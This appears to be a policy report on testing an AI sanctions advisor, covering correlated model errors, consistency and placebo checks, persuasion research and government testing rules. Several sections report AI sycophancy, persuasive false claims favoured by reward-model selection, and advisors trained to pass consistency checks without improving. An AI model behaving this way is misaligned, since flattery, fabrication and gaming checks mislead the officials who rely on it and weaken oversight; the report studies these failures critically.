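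Tests with definite right answers give better evidence. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors, so the correlation may grow as models improve.

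Correlation also limits what a ministry gains from a bigger panel. If every pair among k judges has an error correlation of r, the panel is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than three. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case on average.

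Using models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept a false claim. If each accepts 20% of false claims, both will accept 4% when their errors are independent and 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16 = 9.8% when the correlation is 0.36. They also used simple classifiers to read verdicts from the models' internal activity, and found that pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

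Agreement between models is more informative in some fields. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that consensus across models was the best practical way to choose among candidate answers on several hard reasoning benchmarks, because the models' errors were less correlated. There are many ways to get a calculation wrong, so two models that reach the same number are probably right. Sanctions are closer to the legal questions, because there are only a few plausible answers and the models have all read the same arguments for them.

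A ministry can still choose its panel well. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the team of models that forecast best on 113 questions. Grok 4 was only the third-best model on its own, but removing it hurt the team most because its forecasts differed more from the others'. But models that disagree about which events will happen could still share a mistaken view of what sanctions do.

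Other scoring methods are meant to reward information instead of agreement. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model's answer by how much it helps a second model predict a third model's answer, and reports that this method resists deception. But if all three models share the same error, an answer that repeats it will also improve the prediction.

### When an advisor contradicts itself

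Some errors can be detected without an outcome or a second opinion. If an advisor gives a 35% chance that a target will concede and a 75% chance that it will not, at least one number is wrong. At those odds, the advisor would pay 35 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the target concedes and 75 cents for one that returns $1 if it does not. Someone who sold it both bets would collect $1.10, pay out $1 whatever happened, and keep 10 cents. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures contradictions by the profit a bettor could guarantee from them.

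The same logic connects forecasts that resolve with causal claims that don't. Suppose an advisor thinks that the sender has a 90% chance of imposing sanctions and that the target will concede with probability 30% if it does. Now the tester asks about sanctions imposed from outside. In 90% of possible futures the sender would have imposed them anyway, which contributes 0.9 × 30 = 27 percentage points. The other 10% of futures can add anything from 0 to 10 points. The interventional forecast must therefore be between 27% and 37%, and an advisor that says 50% has contradicted itself. (This assumes that the target reacts to the sanctions and not to the reasons for them.)

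However, the check does little to narrow down the effect. If the advisor also gives a 50% chance of concession when the sender holds back, its forecast for a world where someone prevents sanctions could be anything from 5% to 95%. The effect could then be anywhere from −68 to +32 points, as wide a range as a success rate alone allows.

Testers can also describe the same dispute in different ways. They might ask for the chance that the target holds out rather than concedes, change the order of the facts, or mention that colleagues expect sanctions to fail. Because the facts stay the same, the implied chance of concession should vary no more than it does when the tester repeats one wording. Larger shifts show that the advisor is responding to the wording.

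Passing a coherence check is weaker evidence of accuracy than failing one is of inaccuracy. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, calls coherence necessary but not sufficient for accuracy. In Tetlock's early research, experts' views on whether Reagan won the Cold War matched their politics so closely that the question could have served as a measure of ideology. The opposing views could each be coherent even though at least one had to be wrong.

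Gorbett and colleagues show the same limit in AI models. They paired opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. If both accept only the false one, their answers look just like confident, correct ones. When models have learned to answer such pairs consistently, checking for contradictions misses most of their shared errors. A developer who trains an advisor to pass consistency checks may therefore make the checks less useful without improving its advice.

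### Questions where the effect is zero

Testers can also ask a placebo question, which is about a policy that cannot have had any effect, just as a medical placebo has no active ingredient. For example, a tester could describe a sanctions order that the sender signed in secret and that never took effect because of a clerk's mistake. The target, its banks and its trading partners never heard of it. The tester then asks how much the signature changed the chance that the target conceded, and the correct answer is zero.

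The signature had no effect on the chance of a concession, but it is a sign of a hard dispute, so an advisor that confuses evidence with causes may say that it lowered the chance. Dynomight gives a medical example of this mistake. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but trials suggest that taking vitamin D has little effect. People with high levels also tend to be richer, thinner and less likely to smoke.

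A good placebo question should not be too obvious, since any competent model will recognise that a lost document changes nothing. A harder version could put the mistake in the middle of a long case file, or ask about sanctions that began the day after the target had privately decided to concede. The Covid tournament included something close to a placebo, a $20 billion vaccine prize announced in August 2020. The prize could hardly have saved many lives by December, and the forecasters expected almost no effect.

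An advisor that claims a large effect on a placebo question has made a clear mistake. But one that always answers zero will answer every such question correctly, so the test should also include policies with known effects, such as those from unpublished trials or simulated histories.

The optimist and the sceptic about sanctions could both pass the consistency checks and the placebo questions, and each could find a panel that agrees. A lottery could show which is closer to the truth on average over many disputes, but it could not confirm what either says about any particular dispute.

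## What happens when advice persuades before it has been validated?

A minister still has to decide whether to believe the optimist or the sceptic about sanctions. When people can't check advice against an outcome, they tend to judge it by how fluent, detailed and confident it is, and by whether it fits what they already think. Wrong advice can have all of these qualities. An advisor can therefore gain influence for years without anyone learning whether that influence is deserved.

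### Training for persuasion

Developers train chatbots partly by asking people which of two answers to the same question they prefer, then making answers like the preferred one more likely. Raters can look up the capital of Australia and mark down a false answer. When the question is what a government would have done without sanctions, they have little to judge by except how convincing each answer sounds.

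*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 76,977 British adults, in which persuasion was the explicit goal. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 AI models told to change their minds, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. For some models, the researchers also trained a reward model to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. At each turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift.

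Selection like this can favour falsehoods even if nobody wants to deceive. Suppose 3 of 12 drafts exaggerate the effect of sanctions, and each of these is twice as likely to be ranked first as an accurate one. The system will send an exaggeration 40% of the time, although only 25% of the drafts contain one.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
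| Reward model added to open-source models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Same models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 (March 2025 GPT-4o) |

Models prompted to use facts persuaded people more than models prompted to tell stories or appeal to the listener's morals. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded best when they made many checkable claims, true or not. Falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, because telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation and 30% were inaccurate, which is about seven false claims compared with about one in the average conversation.

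Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. Later experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and listeners' sense that the persuader had made things up. An official who knows the country would presumably catch more false facts, but might be no better at judging a claim about what would have happened without sanctions.

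People also trust AI answers more when the explanations are longer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people AI answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each was to be correct. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when there was no explanation. Longer explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their ratings would rank a correct answer above an incorrect one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities would do so 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained information about the answers' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

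### Telling officials what they want to hear

An advisor can also win approval by agreeing with its user, which is called sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic answers about a personal conflict made people surer that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. Yet participants rated these answers 9% higher in quality and trusted the AI more. A developer who trains a model on such ratings will reinforce its sycophancy.

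BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports that in a study by UNESCO and University College London, users could quickly talk popular models out of even established climate science. Claims about sanctions rest on much weaker evidence, and a made-up consensus in the prompt has already swayed models' answers about policy effects.

Sycophantic advice can improve judgement. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make ten decisions each, drawn from 30 types that included investing, forecasting share prices and supporting public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, then were randomly assigned to chat with an ordinary AI, chat with a more sycophantic one or decide alone. The ordinary AI gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard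 deviations closer together and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected AI advice to push people further apart.

Extra sycophancy weakened this convergence but did not reverse it. Participants also found the more sycophantic AI less useful, which seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' ratings. People may like some validation but not too much. Cheng and colleagues also made a different comparison, between a sycophantic AI and a non-sycophantic one, so their results don't show whether people would have judged better with no AI.

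Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users expect some flattery, discount it and learn from the rest. In Egorov and Sonin's theoretical model (*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, 2026), more sophisticated users interpret slanted advice better, but their sophistication can make the advice itself less informative. Discounting flattery also helps users only if the rest of the advice is reliable, as it was on many of the 30 tasks but may not be when the question is how sanctions affect a particular government.

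### From opinions to decisions

Most persuasion experiments measure opinions, which can fade before anyone acts on them. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study of more than 2,000 Americans in which about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the shift in opinion was 12.9 points immediately after a conversation with AI, but only 1.9 points five to ten months later. A minister who decides on sanctions in the same week as such a conversation will act before the effect has faded.

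AI can also change what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

For a policy advisor, the more worrying decision is whether to answer at all, because "I don't know" is often the honest response to a question about a counterfactual. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions about visual details in films, chosen so that the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI and 3% when they could consult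 it. In another, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with AI, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Paying 10 cents for each right answer and charging 10 cents for each wrong one raised correct answers from 10% to 17% among people with AI available, still about half the rate of people with the same incentives and no AI. These results show that people often fail to notice that they don't know something when they are offered an answer, but not how much harm AI advice does on average, because the questions were designed to mislead. A ministry could not easily use such payments, because nobody can say which counterfactual claims were right.

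*Show me the evidence* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, or handing over a decision that the AI should not make. Over-reliance also happens outside laboratories. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) used three AI models to classify 1,339 recorded AI incidents, and all three agreed that 147 involved over-reliance. These records can't show how common the problem is, because they leave out most uses of AI.

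### What is known about officials

Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey of 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff in which 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Six in ten used it at least daily. AI can still influence an official who asks only for background. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* points out that a chatbot's summary leaves some things out and presents others as the consensus. But a survey of use can't show whether AI changed what officials believed or decided, or whether any change was for the better.

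The nearest experimental evidence on national security comes from trainee officers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. When the AI was wrong and the cadets could check its answer against a guide, they switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time. A comparison group of 702 young people from nine countries did so 18% of the time.

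Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training helps, but they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so other changes could explain some of the gap between the groups. They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which probably overstates distrust. The cadets' 516 trials seem to include cases in which they already had the right answer and had nothing to change, because the total number of easier rounds with AI advice is about the same (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524).

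The cadets' resistance may not carry over to sanctions advice, because they could compare an aircraft's wings with a picture and officials have no similar way to check advice on sanctions. A randomised trial planned in Sri Lanka is a better test of officials. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) describes the trial, which will test whether an AI tool improves officials' use of evidence and is due to run until January 2028.

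### Many offices, one model

Advice can improve every office's judgement and still make the government's combined judgement worse. Suppose five offices estimate the effect of sanctions, each with a typical error of 10 percentage points, and their errors are independent. Each office then consults the same AI, whose typical error is 8 points, and weights the AI's estimate at 60% and its own at 40%.

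| | Typical error of one office | Typical error of the five-office average | Typical spread between offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before consulting the AI | 10 | 4.5 | 10 |
| After consulting the AI | 6.2 | 5.1 | 4 |

Each office is now more accurate and the five agree more closely, but their average is less accurate because they share the AI's error. If the government instead averaged the five original estimates and counted the AI's estimate once, with a weight of about 24%, the typical error would fall to 3.9 points.

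The result depends on the offices making independent errors. If their errors were already correlated at 0.3, consulting the AI would reduce the average's typical error from 6.6 points to 5.5. Nobody appears to have measured this correlation among officials who advise on sanctions, or how it changes when they share a model. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment shows that AI can bring individual choices closer together, but the participants were members of the public who decided separately.

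The supplier of a shared model can also influence every office that uses it at once. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies controlling persuasive AI could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

### Human advisors persuade too

Ministers have always taken advice that nobody had validated. In the 2026 experiments, elite debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points without having to show they were right. Some AI models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, although others were far less accurate. West Point cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from a human analyst as from an AI. Persuasiveness alone is therefore a poor reason to prefer a human advisor.

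The AI differed from the human debaters mainly in how much it wrote and how quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, and by 4.1 after they had practised against it. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, its estimated advantage fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.6).

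### Remedies and the evidence for them

That experiment suggests that keeping the advisor's briefings short is an easy remedy. Its length limits cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. A short briefing can still be wrong, but an official has a better chance of checking 12 claims than 37.

A ministry could also tell its officials that nobody has validated the advisor. Kahn and colleagues described some advisors as extensively tested and others as still undergoing testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the advisor was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), but the description made almost no difference to how often the public changed theirs. A warning may therefore work only for people trained to pay attention to it.

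The evidence for stating uncertainty is more mixed. Steyvers and colleagues found that when an answer's wording, such as "I am not sure", matched the model's internal confidence, people's trust tracked the model's accuracy more closely, but their own answers did not become more accurate. The advisor should give a range for the effect of sanctions, since a minister needs to know if it includes zero. GPT-6 Astra's ranges were fairly reliable on randomised trials, but nobody can check them in a single sanctions dispute, and an unchecked range can look more scientific than it is.

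Asking for the strongest opposing case is sensible but not well tested. Conlon and Schwardmann found that choices converged more when the AI gave a larger share of opposing arguments, but they did not assign that share at random. The wording of the request may also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewing AI-written work were most accurate when "what if" questions prompted their reflection. They were least accurate when asked about assumptions, and did worse than with no prompt. Since the number of claims drives persuasion, the original and opposing cases should also be about equally long.

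If officials write down their own estimate before seeing the AI's, a ministry can measure the AI's influence as the share of the distance they move towards its estimate. An official who starts at 20%, sees advice of 40% and ends at 33% has moved 13 of the 20 points, or 65% of the way. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) collects estimates before and after advice in a game where people play city managers and receive forecasts from AI or a human expert. Recording the first estimates also lets a government average officials' independent views and count the AI's estimate only once. But answering first may not reduce over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues had everyone do so, and the public still switched to the AI's wrong answer 18% of the time.

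The ministry could go further and separate the system that estimates from the one that argues. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters did a labelling task with different kinds of AI help. When the AI was wrong, showing its verdict with evidence and reasoning cut the odds of a correct label by more than half. A rater who would be right 75% of the time unaided would fall to about 58%. Adding the AI's confidence level hardly helped. A verdict with a confidence level but no reasoning cut the odds by about 30%. Raters also did slightly worse with a verdict alone or with help that included no verdict, but neither effect was statistically significant.

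A ministry could train one system only on forecasts and effects that someone can score, and have it give an estimate with a range. A second system could set out the evidence for and against the policy without making a recommendation. Officials would read this evidence and record their own view before seeing the estimate. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement on policy advice. Separating the systems would keep a persuasive argument from changing the estimate, but the estimate could still be wrong, and officials might still trust it too much.

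## How should a government test an AI sanctions advisor before relying on it?

Ministries that want to test a sanctions advisor have few public tests to borrow. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) screened 79,954 records of research on AI and its governance from 2018 to April 2026 and found 12 papers that evaluated AI on statecraft or a close proxy for it. Five covered real-world subjects such as military decisions and territorial disputes. The other seven used strategy games, six of them the board game Diplomacy. None of the 12 titles mentions sanctions.

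The true number is probably higher than 12. Pozniak and Sania screened only titles and abstracts, and governments may run secret tests. They also cite one relevant benchmark that isn't among the 12. A recheck of 500 of the about 79,000 papers that the keyword search rejected found no direct misses, but the search could still have missed a few hundred. Even if Pozniak and Sania missed nine papers for every one they found, though, only 0.15% of the research would be about statecraft.

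### What existing tests measure

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) measures which policies a model tends to recommend. It uses 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, which Jensen and colleagues turned into 66,473 questions by changing the countries involved. In one scenario, a state rejects an old border treaty because the land has valuable resources, and the model must advise it either to accept the treaty or to send in troops. The questions have no answer key, and Jensen and colleagues say they aren't measuring accuracy.

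Jensen and colleagues tested seven models from 2024, all since superseded. When the only choices were force and no force, three of the models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, Russia or India. They call this a country-specific bias. It could partly reflect real differences between the countries, since a blockade is a different policy for a state with a stronger navy. Without known correct answers, nobody can say how much of the gap those differences explain.

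A ministry could still use this kind of test to learn how the list of options affects a model's recommendation. All seven models chose a high level of intervention less often when they also had a middle option, a category that includes sanctions on foreign leaders. That is reasonable if the middle option is better, but it also means an official can change the recommendation by leaving an option off the list. A tester should therefore present the same dispute with several lists of options.

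*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, suggests asking what someone claims about an AI system, what they tested, and whether the two match. A developer might claim that a model gives sound advice on sanctions because it rarely recommended force in a benchmark. That claim doesn't match the test, which didn't cover the effects of sanctions. Tests for other government work are also lacking. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) checked more than 1,300 benchmark papers for realism, relevance to the public sector and two other criteria, and found no benchmark that met all four.

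### Testing tasks instead of statecraft

Pozniak and Sania propose testing an AI on specific tasks from a ministry's real work rather than on its overall skill at foreign policy. The AI might list the governments and companies with a stake in a dispute, draft policy options, or monitor whether a state is keeping an agreement. For each task, researchers would write a "task card" that describes the scenario, the available signals and how those signals might mislead. The test would also specify what a tester can score directly, what experts must judge and what nobody can resolve. Where possible, testers would compare officials alone, the AI alone and the two together.

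Critics may object that nobody should benchmark foreign policy at all. Any score depends on a view of what success means, and ministers might treat a contested political choice as a technical question that the best-scoring model has settled. Pozniak and Sania raise this objection themselves and agree that ranking models on diplomacy as a whole would not be useful.

The objection is strong against grading recommendations. A model that advises against sanctions may give more weight to harm to civilians in the target country, which a tester shouldn't mark as an error. The objection is much weaker against grading a forecast of oil exports, which is right or wrong whatever the tester's politics. Refusing to test the AI also wouldn't stop officials from using it, and they would judge it by how convincing it sounds.

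An advisor can pass a separate test for each task and still be wrong about the effect of sanctions, because nobody can observe what would have happened without them. But a ministry can at least design its tests to show exactly which part of the advice it is taking on trust.

### An oil embargo from claim to score

In a hypothetical case, a country has occupied a neighbour's border district, and a group of governments is considering an embargo on the occupier's oil. Their AI advisor says the embargo would "significantly increase the pressure to withdraw". Nobody can test that claim as worded, so the tester first has the advisor restate it in a form that can be tested.

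| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | From 1 March, a ban on buying, shipping or insuring the target's oil |
| Alternative | No oil embargo, while the current arms embargo and peace talks continue |
| Outcome | International observers report that no occupying troops remain in the district |
| Deadline | 31 August of the following year, 18 months after the start |
| Claim | The embargo raises the chance of withdrawal from 20% to 35%, an effect of 15 points |
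| What would count against it | If oil revenue has not fallen by at least 25% after six months, the advisor will lower the claimed effect to zero |

The target's decision cannot show whether the claim is true, so the last row covers something the tester can check while the embargo is still in force.

The advisor next explains, step by step, how the embargo would lead to a withdrawal. It gives a probability for each step, assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

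| Link | Probability | What the tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| Oil exports are at least 30% lower after six months | 90% | Buyers' customs records and satellite tracking of tankers |
| Oil revenue is at least 25% lower after six months | 80% | Volumes and prices, although secret discounts make the estimate less accurate |
| Evasion restores less than a third of the lost revenue within a year | 70% | Only the disguised sales that investigators find |
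| The leaders themselves bear costs | 60% | Indirect signs that experts must judge, such as cuts in army pay |
| The leaders withdraw, but would otherwise have kept their troops there | 50% | The withdrawal, but not what the leaders would otherwise have done |

The probabilities multiply to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.15, which matches the claimed 15 points. This assumes that the embargo has no effect if any link breaks and never makes the leaders more stubborn. If the product had been 5%, the advisor's estimates would have been inconsistent.

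Writing out the chain can also expose mistakes before the embargo begins, such as a second link that fails even though the first holds. If exports fall by 30% but the embargo raises the oil price by 20%, revenue falls by only 16%, because 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84.

The tester can compute Brier scores for the first three links, with some uncertainty about evasion. Even the first link involves a counterfactual, since a pipeline failure might have reduced exports even without sanctions. But researchers can estimate the effect of sanctions on exports fairly well by comparing the target with other oil exporters, as they do for trade.

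The last link is the hardest to score and has the fewest cases. In 20 such embargoes, the tester could score the first link 20 times, but if the advisor's probabilities are right, the first four links would all hold in only about six.

More cases would not solve the main problem, because they would not show how many targets would have withdrawn without the embargo. Even if 70% of targets withdraw when the first four links hold, the embargo may account for 50 of those percentage points, as the advisor claims, or for only 25. Its overall effect on the chance of withdrawal would be 15 points in the first case and about 7.5 in the second.

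### Baselines and a full log

The tester chooses baselines to compare the advisor with before any results come in. One baseline is the base rate, which forecasts success from past frequencies alone. The tester has to fix the source of that rate in advance, because published success rates depend heavily on how researchers count. For estimates of a sanction's effect, the equivalent baseline is to estimate zero effect every time.

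The second baseline is a team of officials and economists who get the same file as the AI and write down their estimates before seeing its answers. The third is the ministry's previous model. All the questions should concern events after both models' training cutoffs, so that the outcomes aren't in their training data.

Suppose the new advisor has a Brier score of 0.15 on the visible links, against 0.21 for the base rate, 0.16 for the human team and 0.15 for the older model. Its forecasts would be more informative than the base rate, but the ministry would have no reason yet to replace the team or pay for the upgrade.

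The ministry should log all advice, including advice it didn't take. Suppose the advisor recommends sanctions in 20 disputes, and ministers agree in the 12 where they already expected the target to give in. A record of only those 12 would make the advice look better than it was. In the other eight, the tester can still score the advisor's forecasts of what would happen without sanctions.

The log should also include repeated questions. Suppose the advisor's answers to one question give an average effect of 8 points, with a standard deviation of 5. An official who asks ten times and keeps the highest answer will get about 16 points on average.

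Britain already has a suitable format for such records. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the Government Analysis Function's official guidance on checking analysis, describes a log that records each decision, when and why someone made it, and who signed it off. A second log records each assumption, how reliable it is, and how it affects the result. In the oil case, the most important assumption would be that the advisor's claimed effect is real.

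### How much of the claimed effect has to be real?

Suppose the embargo would cost the governments $2 billion and a withdrawal is worth $20 billion to them. The embargo must add at least 2/20 = 10 percentage points to the chance of a withdrawal to break even. The advisor predicts 15 points, for an expected gain of 0.15 × 20 − 2 = $1 billion. But if such effects are on average only half as large as predicted, the governments should expect the embargo to add 7.5 points and lose them $0.5 billion.

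| Share of the claimed effect that is real | Effect (points) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | Gain of $1 billion |
| 86% | 12.9 | Gain of $0.6 billion |
| 67% | 10 | Break-even |
| 50% | 7.5 | Loss of $0.5 billion |
| 0% | 0 | Loss of $2 billion |

The decision therefore depends on whether at least two-thirds of the claimed effect is real. In experiments, the real share was about 86% for GPT-6 Astra and about half for the older GPT-4. Nobody has measured the share for sanctions.

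Doubt about the advisor affects the decision in the same way as a known exaggeration. If the ministry thinks the embargo is equally likely to have the claimed 15-point effect or none, the expected effect is again 7.5 points. The embargo might also backfire and lower the chance of withdrawal by 5 points. If the ministry thinks the chance of this is more than one in four, and otherwise believes the claim, it should not go ahead, because the expected effect is below the 10 points needed to justify the embargo (at exactly one in four, 0.75 × 15 − 0.25 × 5 = 10).

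The ministry should do this calculation before paying for more tests. If a withdrawal were worth $30 billion, the break-even would be 6.7 points, and the embargo would be justified even if its effect were half what the advisor claims. At $10 billion, the break-even would be 20 points, and the embargo would be a mistake even if the advisor were exactly right.

A planned review can make the decision depend less on the last link. Suppose the embargo costs $0.7 billion in the first six months and $1.3 billion after that. The governments could agree to lift it after six months if exports or revenue have not fallen far enough. The advisor's estimated probability of that shortfall is 28%, so the expected cost falls to 0.7 + 0.72 × 1.3 ≈ $1.64 billion, and the break-even falls to about 8.2 points. The halved claim is still below that. A target that knows about the review may also try to hold out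 until then.

### What governments require so far

Some American rules would require much of this testing, but they may not apply to a sanctions advisor. The White House budget office's memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025) covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before use, compare its expected benefits with existing processes and monitor its performance. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system must review their assessment.

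The memo's list of AI uses presumed to be high-impact includes relying on AI to enforce sanctions, for example to decide whether a tanker has broken an embargo. The list doesn't include advice on whether to impose the embargo, although it is not exhaustive. The memo also exempts small pilot programs and does not cover national security systems. An AI that helps fine a single shipping company could therefore face stricter tests than one that helps decide whether to impose the embargo.

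The White House sent *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to the State Department and the Treasury, among others, in June 2026. It ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days and standard testing methods within 120. The memo requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines reliability as performing "as required", so an advisor could meet the standard and still be wrong about what sanctions cause, unless someone writes a requirement for causal claims and finds a way to check it.

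*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, from the American privacy group EPIC, objects that the previous framework identified high-impact uses and set minimum safeguards, and that the new memo has no equivalent. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calls the new standard precise and notes that the government will now do its testing in-house. A realistic test of a sanctions advisor needs secret cables, which in-house testers can use, but outsiders will find it harder to check their results.

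British guidance fits policy analysis better. The Government Analysis Function treats AI as a "black box", a model whose workings nobody can easily inspect, and gives more weight to validation of its output by subject experts. It requires someone independent of the analyst to check all analysis, and for complex work it recommends tests against independent reference cases. Testers can find such cases for oil exports, but not for the effect of sanctions on a government's decisions.

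Britain also has a framework for testing AI, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*. *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a post from the government's digital office, CDDO, presents it as a shared baseline that any department can adapt. Under the framework, departments should set performance targets in advance, test AI in the conditions where they will use it, and test it again whenever it changes. The framework lists 21 qualities to check, from security to accessibility, but does not include whether causal claims are true.

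### A scale of reliance

The Government Analysis Function also calls for more checking when a decision depends heavily on one analysis than when that analysis is part of a broad evidence base. The evidence a ministry demands for an AI advisor should likewise depend on how the ministry will use it.

| Use of the advisor | Example from the oil case | Evidence the ministry needs first |
|---|---|---|
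| Finding evidence | Summarise studies of past embargoes | Officials check a sample of summaries against the sources and count errors and omissions |
| Forecasting visible events | Say how far oil exports will fall | Many live forecasts that beat the base rate and the older model |
| Forecasting the target's decision | Give the chance of withdrawal under the embargo | The same for real disputes, plus a comparison with the human team |
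| Estimating an effect | Claim that the embargo adds 15 points | Accurate effect sizes in new trials and diplomatic games, correct answers to placebo questions, and an explicit discount for unproven transfer |
| Recommending action | Advise the governments to impose the embargo | Evidence from real policy decisions, ideally with some randomisation, that enough of the claimed effects is real, as well as ministers' own judgement of what the costs and benefits are worth |

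Officials can move from an approved use to one further down this table without noticing. For example, a ministry may approve an advisor only for forecasts, but an official might then subtract one forecast from another and report the difference as the effect of sanctions. Each briefing should therefore state which use the ministry has approved. The approval should expire on a fixed date, or earlier if the developer changes the model.

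The ministry can also demand less evidence for measures that do little harm if mistaken and are easy to reverse, such as a travel ban on ten officials. An oil embargo needs more evidence because it can cause shortages that continue after the governments lift it.

Suppose the advisor in the oil case has passed the tests for forecasting the target's decision, but not those for estimating an effect. The governments can use its forecasts to plan the embargo and the six-month review. They should treat its estimate of 15 points as one opinion, and ask whether their officials would expect an effect of at least 10 points without it. If not, the case for the embargo depends on the advisor alone, and the governments don't have the evidence to justify relying on it in that way.
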